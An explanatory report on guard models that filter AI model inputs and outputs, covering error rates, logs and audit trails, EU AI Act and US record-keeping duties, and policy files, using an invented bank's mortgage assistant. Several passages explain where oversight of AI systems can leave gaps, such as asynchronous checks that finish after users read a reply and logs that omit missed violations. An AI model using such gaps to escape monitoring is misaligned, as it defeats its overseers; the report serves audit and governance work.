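# Connecting AI safety filters to audit and governance: what must be recorded, tested and proved

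## What safety filters, audit trails and audits are

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Sometimes it produces text its operator would never have approved, such as instructions for a crime or an interest rate the company does not offer. Organisations that offer language models to the public therefore often add safety filters, which are components that check what goes into or comes out of a model and can block, change or flag it. Auditors, regulators and courts increasingly want proof that the filters worked, and most of that proof has to come from records the organisation kept at the time.

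### One request through the pipeline

An invented bank has a mortgage assistant that handles a million requests a month, screened by one guard model. A guard model is a safety filter that is a machine-learning model, usually a small language model trained to classify text against a policy. The policy is the bank's written rules, with a version number, on what content and actions it allows. A customer with eighteen years left on a mortgage asks the assistant what the monthly payment would be over fifteen years.

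1. The input check comes first. The bank's software sends the message to the guard model, which tests it for harmful requests and for jailbreaks, meaning messages written to trick a model into breaking its rules. This one passes.
2. Retrieval follows. A search program pulls the relevant passages from the bank's own documents, here the pages on changing a mortgage term. The guard model can test whether those passages bear on the question at all.
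3. The main model then receives the question, the passages and the bank's standing instructions.
4. To get the figure, the main model issues a tool call: a structured request to another program, in this case a payment calculator. The guard model can compare the call with the tool's definition. In an example from IBM's documentation for its guard model, Granite Guardian, the tool expects a field called "aweme_id", the call supplies "video_id" instead, and the guard model flags it.
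5. The output check covers the draft reply, both for harmful content and for groundedness, which means whether the retrieved text supports what the draft claims. A draft that promises no early-repayment charge, when the retrieved page lists one, should fail.
6. The software sends the reply, or puts a refusal in its place, or hands the conversation to a member of staff.

The fourth step deserves close attention because some tools act before any output check has run. A wrong call to a calculator does no harm, but a wrong call to another tool could submit an application or change an address.

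Each check takes time and computing power, so operators try to limit both. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two ways the company does this. Small, fast classifiers pick out content that needs a closer look, and only that content goes to a slower reasoning model. In some cases the slower model also runs asynchronously, so the conversation doesn't wait for it. An asynchronous check can still lead to an intervention, but the user may have read part of the reply by then. Two companies that truthfully say they check every output may therefore differ in how thoroughly they check it and whether they finish before the user sees it.

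### What a guard model receives and returns

The basic design comes from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta. The guard model receives a numbered list of forbidden categories with a description of each, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. The model labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, under the code for criminal planning.

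That output, called the verdict, is a label, often with a category and a score. Later models vary the form. NVIDIA's current model labels the user's message and the response separately, so when someone asks how to steal money and the assistant refuses, it labels the message unsafe and the response safe. The Chinese developer Qwen (2025) added risk levels to the categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard returns its reasoning along with its conclusion.

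The score comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next word. *Shieldstral*, a 2026 paper on Mistral AI's guard model of that name, gives the simplest version. The model receives a yes/no question about the content, and *Shieldstral* (2026) defines the score as

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P is the probability of each word as the answer. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, refine this a little: they look at the twenty likeliest next words and add up all the variants of "yes" and of "no" before taking the ratio. A score of 0.75 measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes". It amounts to a 75% chance of a real violation only if someone has compared the scores with correctly labelled cases and found that they match.

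A threshold turns the score into an action by setting the level above which a verdict counts as a violation. *Shieldstral* uses 0.5, but operators can change this, and Padhi and colleagues expect each deployment to choose its own value. The bank might block everything above 0.9 and send scores between 0.5 and 0.9 to a human reviewer. A customer's message that scores 0.75 would then wait for review, while a competitor using the same guard model with a single threshold of 0.8 would let it through. The operator's staff make these choices, so they will not appear in the model's documentation.

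### Keyword rules, refusals and guard models

The oldest filters are lists of forbidden words. In 1996, residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for the internet service AOL because its profanity filter matched an offensive four-letter word inside the town's name. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) retells the story as a warning. Auditors like keyword rules because anyone can read a rule and see exactly why it fired, but such rules cannot distinguish a customer who is reporting a fraud from one who is planning it.

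Trained classifiers came next. Their developers collect thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. OpenAI points out that such a classifier never receives the policy itself, so changing the policy has no effect until someone relabels the examples and retrains the classifier. Inan and colleagues also faulted the moderation services available in 2023 because none distinguished the user's messages from the assistant's, and each enforced one fixed policy.

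A guard model can take the policy as part of its input. This matters to the bank because none of the six categories in Llama Guard's original list, which include violence, weapons and criminal planning, covers unsuitable financial advice. With a policy-adaptive guard model, the bank can write a rule against such advice in plain language and apply it the same day. Only testing can show whether the model applies the rule as the bank meant it. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its own policy-reading model.

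Developers also train the main model itself to refuse harmful requests, and often no other protection is needed. But a refusal is ordinary text with no score or category attached, so the bank would need another classifier just to count refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on another open guard model, argues for a separate guard because an operator can update, calibrate and monitor it without changing the assistant. The guard differs from the assistant more in role than in technology, since a general-purpose model can also serve as a guard. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of filtering systems, includes Claude, GPT and Gemini models alongside the specialised guards.

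Llama Guard appeared in December 2023, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Google's ShieldGemma, the research model WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian followed in 2024, and Meta had released Llama Guard 4 by 2025. Training sets grew quickly. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists 1.91 million samples for PolyGuard in 2025, and Mistral AI's Shieldstral used about 54 million. The models stayed small, mostly between one and nine billion parameters according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), though even these need a graphics processor to answer without a noticeable delay. Current releases include Granite Guardian 4.1, which Ollama (2026), a distributor of open models, dates to April 2026. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite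 4.1 family of models* presents it as the direct replacement for version 3.3. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety came out in June, Shieldstral in August and Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B, which scores several categories in one pass, in October.

### Counting the errors

Every filter misses some violations and flags some harmless items. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of the bank's million monthly requests violate its policy, and that the guard model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The requests then fall into four groups, which are violations caught, violations missed, harmless requests flagged and harmless requests passed.

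| | Real violation | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the filter catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, here 900 of 10,890, or about 8%. Although the filter sounds accurate, about eleven out of twelve items it sends to the bank's reviewers are harmless, because violations are rare. If 100,000 requests a month were violations, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 91%.

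Raising the threshold moves items from the top row of the table to the bottom, which reduces false alarms but increases missed violations. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

The false positive rate also depends on what people send. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) estimates it by running the guard model on three sets of questions and images that the company assumes are all safe. The rates range from 0.1% to 6%, and the highest is for a set of document images, which are roughly what mortgage customers upload.

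The bank can fill in one row more easily than the other. Its reviewers can read the 10,890 flagged items and count the real violations, which gives the precision. The 100 missed violations are among the 989,110 unflagged requests, and a reviewer picking at random would read nearly 10,000 requests, on average, to find each violation. A company that reports only on its flagged items has measured its precision but not its recall.

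### Logs, traces and audit trails

A log is any stored record of events produced by a system. Engineers keep logs mainly to find faults. One line of the bank's log might hold a time, a score of 0.31 and the word "allow".

A trace is the linked records of every step taken to serve one request, usually joined by a shared identifier. It lets people reconstruct a single case. If the customer complains that the fifteen-year figure was wrong, an engineer can use the trace to see which documents the search returned and which numbers the main model sent to the calculator.

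An audit trail is a time-ordered, protected record that links technical events to the people and approvals behind them. It lets someone who was not there check what happened without relying on the bank's word. For the request that scored 0.31, the trail would add which version of the policy was in force, who had approved the threshold and when, and who, if anyone, had reviewed the case. A bank can have years of logs but no audit trail if nothing in the logs connects a score to a named person's decision.

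An audit trail needs version numbers, among other things. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM Research had to show versioned policies when auditors examined its model development against ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Some laws, notably the EU's AI Act, also require logs to be kept.

### Kinds of audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards set in advance. It calls a system auditable when its documentation, data and logs make such an evaluation possible, whether or not anyone can explain how the model works. This distinction is helpful for guard models, because an auditor can establish what the bank did with a model's output even though nobody can fully explain why the model produced 0.31 and not 0.52.

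Audits differ by who orders them. The bank's own staff carry out an internal audit. They have the best access and can fix what they find, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the results and do not regard them as independent. In a customer-commissioned audit, the buyer of a service examines its supplier or hires a firm to do so. For example, the bank might audit the company that hosts its guard model. The contract sets what the auditor may look at, and the report usually belongs to the customer. An independent audit comes from a body that neither side controls, such as a regulator, a certification body or a group of researchers. Some independent auditors act without an invitation. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica, which investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and found racial bias. Companies generally pay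 the bodies that certify them, so the independence of those audits depends on who chose the scope and who could change the findings.

Audits also differ in what they examine. An audit of the model tests the guard model by itself, typically on labelled examples. An audit of the system checks whether the software called the guard model on every request, with the approved threshold, and what happened when the guard model failed to respond. An audit of the organisation examines who writes the policy, who approves changes and whether reviewers do their work. The bank's guard model could score very well in a model audit while a programming error left the output check switched off for half of March.

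An audit of how a company develops AI is easy to mistake for a test of its safety filter. IBM announced that Granite was the only open language model family with ISO 42001 certification, after an external audit that took months. The auditors examined IBM's AI development process, so the certificate is good evidence of how IBM manages its work, but not of how many violations its safety filter, Granite Guardian, would catch at a bank.

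### What different evidence can establish

In auditing, a control is a measure meant to reduce a stated risk, and a safety filter is one. Auditors distinguish a control's design from its operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked throughout a period. If a regulator asks a bank to show that its filter was effective in March, legal texts and standards establish what the bank had to record, but not whether it did. Published designs show that engineers can build a certain kind of record, and sometimes what resources this takes. Cryptographic techniques can expose later changes to an entry, but they don't detect an entry that was false from the start. One such technique is a hash chain, a list in which each record holds a digital fingerprint of the one before.

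Controlled experiments measure how often a guard model's verdicts are right on test material, which may differ greatly from the mortgage questions a bank receives in a month. Audit statistics use the bank's own traffic. A random sample of March's requests can put a limit on the error rate for the whole month, as long as the log the auditor samples from is complete. Studies of organisations can establish whether reviewers and approvers behave as the procedures assume, but they usually cover only a handful of firms. Data and cases from deployed systems are the only direct evidence of what happened in use, but they heavily over-represent failures that somebody noticed.

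## What laws and standards require to be recorded

The EU's AI Act requires the makers and users of certain AI systems to log events, but it doesn't specifically require companies to record their safety filters' verdicts. Makers and users have to work out whether a verdict is one of the events that matter. The logging rules don't cover most chatbots, so a bank whose regulator asks about its assistant's activity in March first has to find out whether the rules apply to that assistant.

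The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A bank that builds a mortgage assistant on another company's language model and runs it under its own brand is both, even though it did not train the model.

### Which chatbots and filters the logging rules cover

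The AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the full Act with this year's changes marked, sets out two categories of high-risk system. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Medical devices are the usual example. The second covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

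The Annex III list includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, but not telling a customer the monthly cost of a fifteen-year mortgage. The bank's assistant is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules as long as it only explains and calculates. A product manager could, in an afternoon, change it to take a customer's income and debts and say whether the bank would lend, which would probably bring it under those rules.

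Some systems on the list are exempt under Article 6(3), for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning before launch and give the document to the authorities on request.

The Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if it belongs to one of the regulated products or to the critical infrastructure on the Annex III list. Since July 2026 it has defined a safety component partly by its purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A guard model that screens for self-harm seems to meet that definition, but on an ordinary chatbot it would not be high-risk, because it belongs to neither category. A filter inside a high-risk system is part of that system, so the system's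 logging duties apply to it.

The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers, including any that supply its filter, that secures the information and technical access it needs to comply. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool or component is a general-purpose AI model. A bank that downloads an open guard model may therefore have no supplier obliged to help it with documentation. The article does not specify whether a small language model trained to classify text counts as "general-purpose".

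The Act's duties for ordinary chatbots concern disclosure more than record-keeping. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, whatever a system's risk class. These rules require that people be told they are talking to a machine, but they don't require a log to prove it.

EU lawmakers mention filters almost by name in one place, the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation amends the Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble lists possible safeguards, among them "runtime prompt guardrails, content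 classification and filtering mechanisms". Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

The ban does not require a log or set a retention period, but whether an image generator is lawful can depend on its filter. A company would have trouble showing that its product was lawful without a record of which filter was running, what misuse people reported and what it changed in response.

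### The new dates, and the systems that escape them

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and August 2027, but the amending regulation, often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The EU said it did this mainly because the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. Papers and compliance guides written before the summer of 2026 usually still give 2 August 2026 as the start date.

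The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain the rules on classification, logging, human oversight and record-keeping. The articles on post-market monitoring and serious incidents are in a later chapter, and White & Case stresses that the delay is limited to the third.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the operator of a high-risk system that was on the market before the new rules apply has to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. If at least one unit was lawfully marketed before then, later units of the same type and model get the same treatment. A bank that launches a credit assistant in November 2027 and does not change its design may therefore never have to keep a log under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

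Operators adjust filters all the time, so what counts as a significant change will matter a great deal. Moving a threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 presumably does not count, but replacing the main language model might. A bank that relies on this exemption needs dated records of every version to show that the design stayed the same.

### What Article 12 asks of a log

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logging must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the deployer monitor the system in operation. A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

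The article lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a database for a face. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems.

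So a provider has to reason from the purposes. If the bank's guard model blocks a jailbreak, stops responding for an hour or starts running with a new threshold, it is hard to argue that the event is irrelevant to risk. The case is less clear for a routine message that passes with a score of 0.02. A provider could plausibly read Article 12 as requiring it to log only flagged items. An auditor could not then estimate recall, because the log would omit every violation the model missed.

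Article 12 also does not require the log to be protected against later editing. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Without an explanation of the scale, for example, a deployer can do little with a column of scores.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, or stop the system. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people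 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act does not say what records should show that human oversight took place, except for biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match. A bank could train its reviewers well and give them a working override button, yet keep no record proving that a particular reviewer could have used it at a given time.

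### How long to keep the records

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Many summaries mention only the six-month minimum and omit the requirement that the period suit the system's purpose. If complaints about a system typically take a year to surface, six months is hard to defend as appropriate.

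Documentation must be kept much longer than logs. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation and the documentation of its quality management system for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. These documents must cover, among other things, how the provider tests the system and who in management is responsible for what. If a recruitment agency runs a high-risk screening tool through March and deletes that month's logs in October, a regulator who arrives in November will find detailed documents on how the tool and its filter were supposed to work but almost no record of what they did.

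Under a separate rule, banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that EU financial services law already requires. If the mortgage assistant were high-risk, banking rules would therefore probably determine how long its logs are kept in practice.

National authorities can obtain logs from a provider on a reasoned request. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, the power to order an operator to retain all the data and documents that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. Whether or not a system is high-risk, this power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include the best-known chatbots, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National supervisors generally oversee financial institutions instead. A retention order can prevent future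 deletions, but it doesn't help if the company has already erased the logs or never made them.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

Articles 72 and 73 cover high-risk systems once they are in use. Monitoring after sale means that the provider collects and reviews experience from the system's use to spot any need for correction. This monitoring has to follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to impose a uniform template for the plan, but it now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with an optional template.

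Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. All deadlines run from the moment the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The general limit is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

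For a safety filter, the most likely trigger for an incident report is a breach of fundamental rights. For example, the guard model on a credit assistant might wrongly block applicants who write in a particular dialect, most of whom belong to one ethnic group. To establish that within 15 days, someone has to find the blocked messages, identify which version of the filter blocked them, and compare them with the messages that passed. Latham & Watkins notes that in sectors with their own incident reporting, only fundamental rights violations would go through Article 73, so this kind of case would still be reported under it.

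Under the same article, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who rushes to repair the filter by retraining the guard model and overwriting the old version could unintentionally destroy evidence.

The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. Every such system in use today was also on the market before that date, so it falls under the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2). Read literally, the duty currently binds almost nobody, but a provider with a death to report in 2027 would be rash to rely on that reading. Official guidance has not settled the matter. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance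 on incident reporting in September of that year, but no final version had followed by late July 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

### Standards that fill in the detail

Lawmakers left the contents of a log to technical standards. The relevant European draft is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The "pr" means the standard is still provisional. If the Commission lists the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will have a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the provider complies with the matching parts of the Act until someone shows otherwise.

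The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, which reached its final draft in spring 2026. It describes what an AI system should be able to log and how to structure the information. The standard offers good engineering advice, but following an international standard does not on its own give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that IBM's Granite development is certified against, includes a control on event logs. An organisation following it decides at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, and keeps them at least while the system is in use. The organisation also chooses what to log and how long to keep it, so one certified company can record a score and a policy version for every message while another records little more than timestamps.

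The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in production and document how they handle incidents, but it prescribes no log format. The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is a checklist with a chapter on monitoring and logging. Each requirement is testable, so an assessor can pass or fail a system on each item. The checklist binds a company only if a contract or the company's own policy requires it, but a checklist is more useful than a framework to a customer who wants to know exactly what a supplier logs.

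### American rules that already apply

The EU's logging rules do not apply yet, but some older and narrower laws do. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers, to keep the communications they send and receive about their business for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that keeps a complete trail of changes from which the original can be rebuilt.

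The rule applies whether or not a human wrote the message, so a chatbot's answer to a customer about an investment would ordinarily count as a communication from the firm. The rule may not cover the filter's decisions, because a blocked draft was never sent to anyone and it is doubtful that a guard model's score in a database counts as a communication. A brokerage can therefore keep a complete, unalterable archive of what its assistant told customers and have no record of what the filter blocked.

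California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closer to a reporting duty for filters. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not bots used only for customer service. Operators must have a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts that includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many of these referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The report may not contain personal information about users.

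The first report will cover 2026, so an operator that has not been counting referrals since January is already missing data it will need. The total will also be hard to interpret. Ten thousand referrals could mean that a filter detects nearly everyone in danger, that it detects only a tenth of them, or that it sends a hotline number to many people who are not in danger. The law requires a count of referrals, which is not enough to calculate the filter's recall or precision.

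### The pull of data-protection law

The requirements described so far lead companies to keep more records, but European data-protection law limits the personal data they may keep. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. It may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. The AI Act's amended Article 2(7) leaves both rules and the rest of the GDPR unchanged, and the Act's six-month minimum for logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise. According to the White & Case alert, the Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

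The bank faces this conflict because people who ask about mortgages also mention divorces, illnesses and lost jobs. A filter that attaches a label such as "self-harm" to a named customer adds a claim about that person's health, which may be false. The imagined filter in the earlier calculation had a precision of about 8%, so a bank that stored all of its flags for years would be keeping mostly false records about its customers.

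The bank could keep the scores and version numbers for a long time and delete the message text early. This respects data minimisation but limits the audit, because nobody can check whether a score of 0.75 was right without reading what the customer wrote. Removing names from the text helps somewhat, though a person's account of their own divorce and mortgage may still identify them. Under the law, the organisation chooses how long to keep each kind of data and must justify that choice. Its position is weakest if it has no stated reason, whether it keeps logs for two weeks or ten years. A court can override any such schedule by ordering a company to preserve records for a lawsuit.

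The problem is more acute when checking a filter for bias, because the auditor needs data such as ethnicity or religion, which the bank is normally not allowed to process. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, permits this processing in exceptional cases, including for systems outside the high-risk class. The organisation may use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be sufficient, must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and may not give other parties access. Read literally, the last condition keeps the data from an outside auditor, whose findings are the most likely to be believed.

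### Whether a log is enough to show compliance

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can satisfy Article 12 and still be useless for showing human oversight under Article 14. If so, a complete log does not prove compliance, though vendors and compliance officers sometimes treat it as proof.

The argument starts from a definition. Let D be a yes-or-no question of fact about particular events, such as whether a human could have intervened, and let E be the record. The record answers the question if there is some procedure f for which

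f(E) = the true answer to D

in every case that the question covers. It follows that if two different situations would leave exactly the same record, and the true answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other, then no procedure can recover the answer from that record.

A line in the bank's log from 12 March records a score of 0.75, sent to review at 10:00 and allowed at 10:04. The reply could have been held while a trained reviewer with the power to block it read the conversation and approved it. The same line would appear if the check ran asynchronously and the customer read the reply at 10:01, in which case the reviewer's approval changed nothing. The line therefore cannot show whether oversight was possible, even if the log is impossible to alter.

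According to Janssen, a record can settle such questions only if it has typing and shows the relevant relation between events. Typing means assigning events to the categories the law uses, for example by marking a document as protected personal data. The relation might be that one piece of information came from another, or that a person's authority was valid when they used it. The paper works through the question about intervention and three others: whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether an information barrier held, and whether someone's delegated authority was valid when used.

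The information barrier is the most persuasive of the four. One AI agent in a firm may read confidential documents about a planned takeover, while another may send messages to the firm's traders. Each action is permitted, so a log of these actions will show no violation. The barrier is breached if information passes from the first agent to the second. An ordinary action log would not reveal this, however many entries it held, because it does not record where the content of a message came from.

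The argument is close to a truism, since nobody can answer a question from a record that lacks the information needed to answer it. Janssen concedes that the criterion would be trivial if the records companies keep already contained the missing information. The paper proposes an experiment to test this, in which three panels of practitioners would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first panel would see only an action log, the second a log that also shows where information came from, and the third that same log plus the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. Nobody had run the experiment when the paper appeared.

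The legal half of the argument is open to two objections. First, Article 12 requires a log that captures the events relevant to monitoring the system, so a regulator could well decide that a log too bare to support monitoring fails Article 12 too. The paper itself labels it a contestable inference that a bare log could pass Article 12 but fail to support Article 14. Second, Article 14 is mainly a design requirement. A provider can show with technical documents and a demonstration that reviewers are able to stop a reply, without proving it again for every reply. Auditors can also combine sources, and a staff rota and a list of access rights may together supply what the log lacks.

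These objections narrow the argument but do not refute it. Design documents can show that the bank's reviewers were generally able to intervene, but not that they could do so at 10:00 on 12 March, which is what a dispute with a customer will be about. The paper also notes that a record with all the right categories and relations can still be incomplete or false. A company that says "we log everything" has described only how much it records, so a regulator still needs to ask which questions those records can be used to answer.

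In the table of duties below, "listed uses" are the high-risk uses in Annex III, and "products" are the regulated products in Annex I.

| Duty | Who bears it | What to keep or report | How long | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | Nothing yet; the system must be able to log relevant events automatically | Lifetime of the system | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
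| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under their control | As long as the purpose requires, at least six months; financial institutions follow financial services law | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider of a high-risk system | Technical and quality-management documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service | Same dates |
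| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Provider (design) and deployer (staff) of a high-risk system | No general record specified | Not specified | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Monitoring plan, within the technical documentation | As for the technical documentation | 2 August 2026 on paper; older systems largely exempt |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Report of each serious incident, within 15, 10 or 2 days | Not specified | 2 August 2026 on paper; older systems largely exempt |
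| AI Act, Article 75a(6) | Operators that the AI Office supervises | Whatever data and documents the Office orders them to retain | As ordered | 2 August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 event-log control | Organisations that adopt the standard | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | The organisation decides | On adoption |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Business communications sent and received | Three years | Already in force |
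| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly count of crisis referrals, and protocols | Not specified | Law in force since 1 January 2026; reports from 1 July 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 5 | Anyone who decides why and how to process personal data | Only the personal data the purpose requires | No longer than the purpose requires | 25 May 2018 |

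## How a filter's verdict is tied to policy, review and approval

A guard model's verdict has no effect until somebody decides what should follow from it. In a well-run organisation, that decision is part of a loop. Staff assess an application's risks, accept some and write a policy to reduce the rest. Engineers turn the policy into instructions for the guard model, whose verdicts trigger actions such as blocking a reply or sending a case to human reviewers. The reviewers' findings may lead the organisation to open an incident, move a threshold or rewrite the policy. Someone with the authority must approve any change to the threshold or policy.

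Suppose the bank forbids its mortgage assistant to give financial advice, and a reviewer finds a reply telling a customer to shorten her mortgage. If she received that reply, the bank has an incident. If the guard model scored it 0.7 and the bank blocks only above 0.8, the threshold may be too high. Reviewers may also disagree about whether "most people in your position choose fifteen years" counts as advice. In that case the policy is unclear, and moving the threshold won't help.

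Reviewers mostly read what the filter flagged, which biases their feedback. The invented bank's filter flags 10,890 requests a month, which take 363 hours to read at two minutes each. Nearly all of that time goes on false alarms, so the reviewers have good reason to ask for a higher threshold, and nobody sends them the violations that the filter missed. Unless the bank also gives them a sample of unflagged conversations, its corrections will tend to make the filter more lenient.

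### From a risk to a written rule

The policy tools that Baracaldo and colleagues published in August 2026 include a schema, or fixed layout, for writing policy rules. Policy files use YAML, a plain-text format of labelled lines that both lawyers and software can read. Older policy languages were built for access control, which determines whether a user may open a file, and have no way to specify what a reply may contain.

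A short policy for the invented bank could look like this:

```yaml
risk_group: unsuitable_financial_advice
risk_group_id: 3
description: Mortgage assistant that explains and calculates but does not advise
policy_version: v1.0
risks:
  - risk: mortgage_term_advice
    risk_id: 3.1
    description: Requests for advice on changing a mortgage term
    reason_denial: REGULATED_ADVICE
    short_reply_type: ESCALATE_TO_HUMAN
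    exception: MORTGAGE_ADVICE_EXCEPTION
    policy:
      reply_cannot_contain:
        - A recommendation to shorten, extend or keep the term
        - A claim that the customer can afford a given payment
      reply_may_contain:
        - Monthly payments and total interest for any term
        - Charges listed in the bank's own documents
        - An offer to speak to a mortgage adviser
```

The opening lines name a group of related risks and the setting in which the rules apply. One of these lines, `policy_version`, can easily mislead auditors because Baracaldo and colleagues define it as the version of the schema, not of the bank's rules. They tracked the rules in git, a program that keeps the history of files, with drafts in a folder numbered 0.1 and approved policies in one numbered 1.0. A bank could therefore rewrite its advice rule five times and correctly leave this field at v1.0.

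Each risk then has a name, a number, a description of the requests it covers and a code for the reason to refuse. The two lists at the end set the rule. A reply must never contain anything under `reply_cannot_contain`, while `reply_may_contain` lists what is acceptable, so that the guard model does not flag every reply that mentions a fifteen-year term. Many replies will fall under neither list. For example, if the assistant calls one term "better value", the bank's reviewers will have to decide whether that is a recommendation, and someone should then add their decision to the file.

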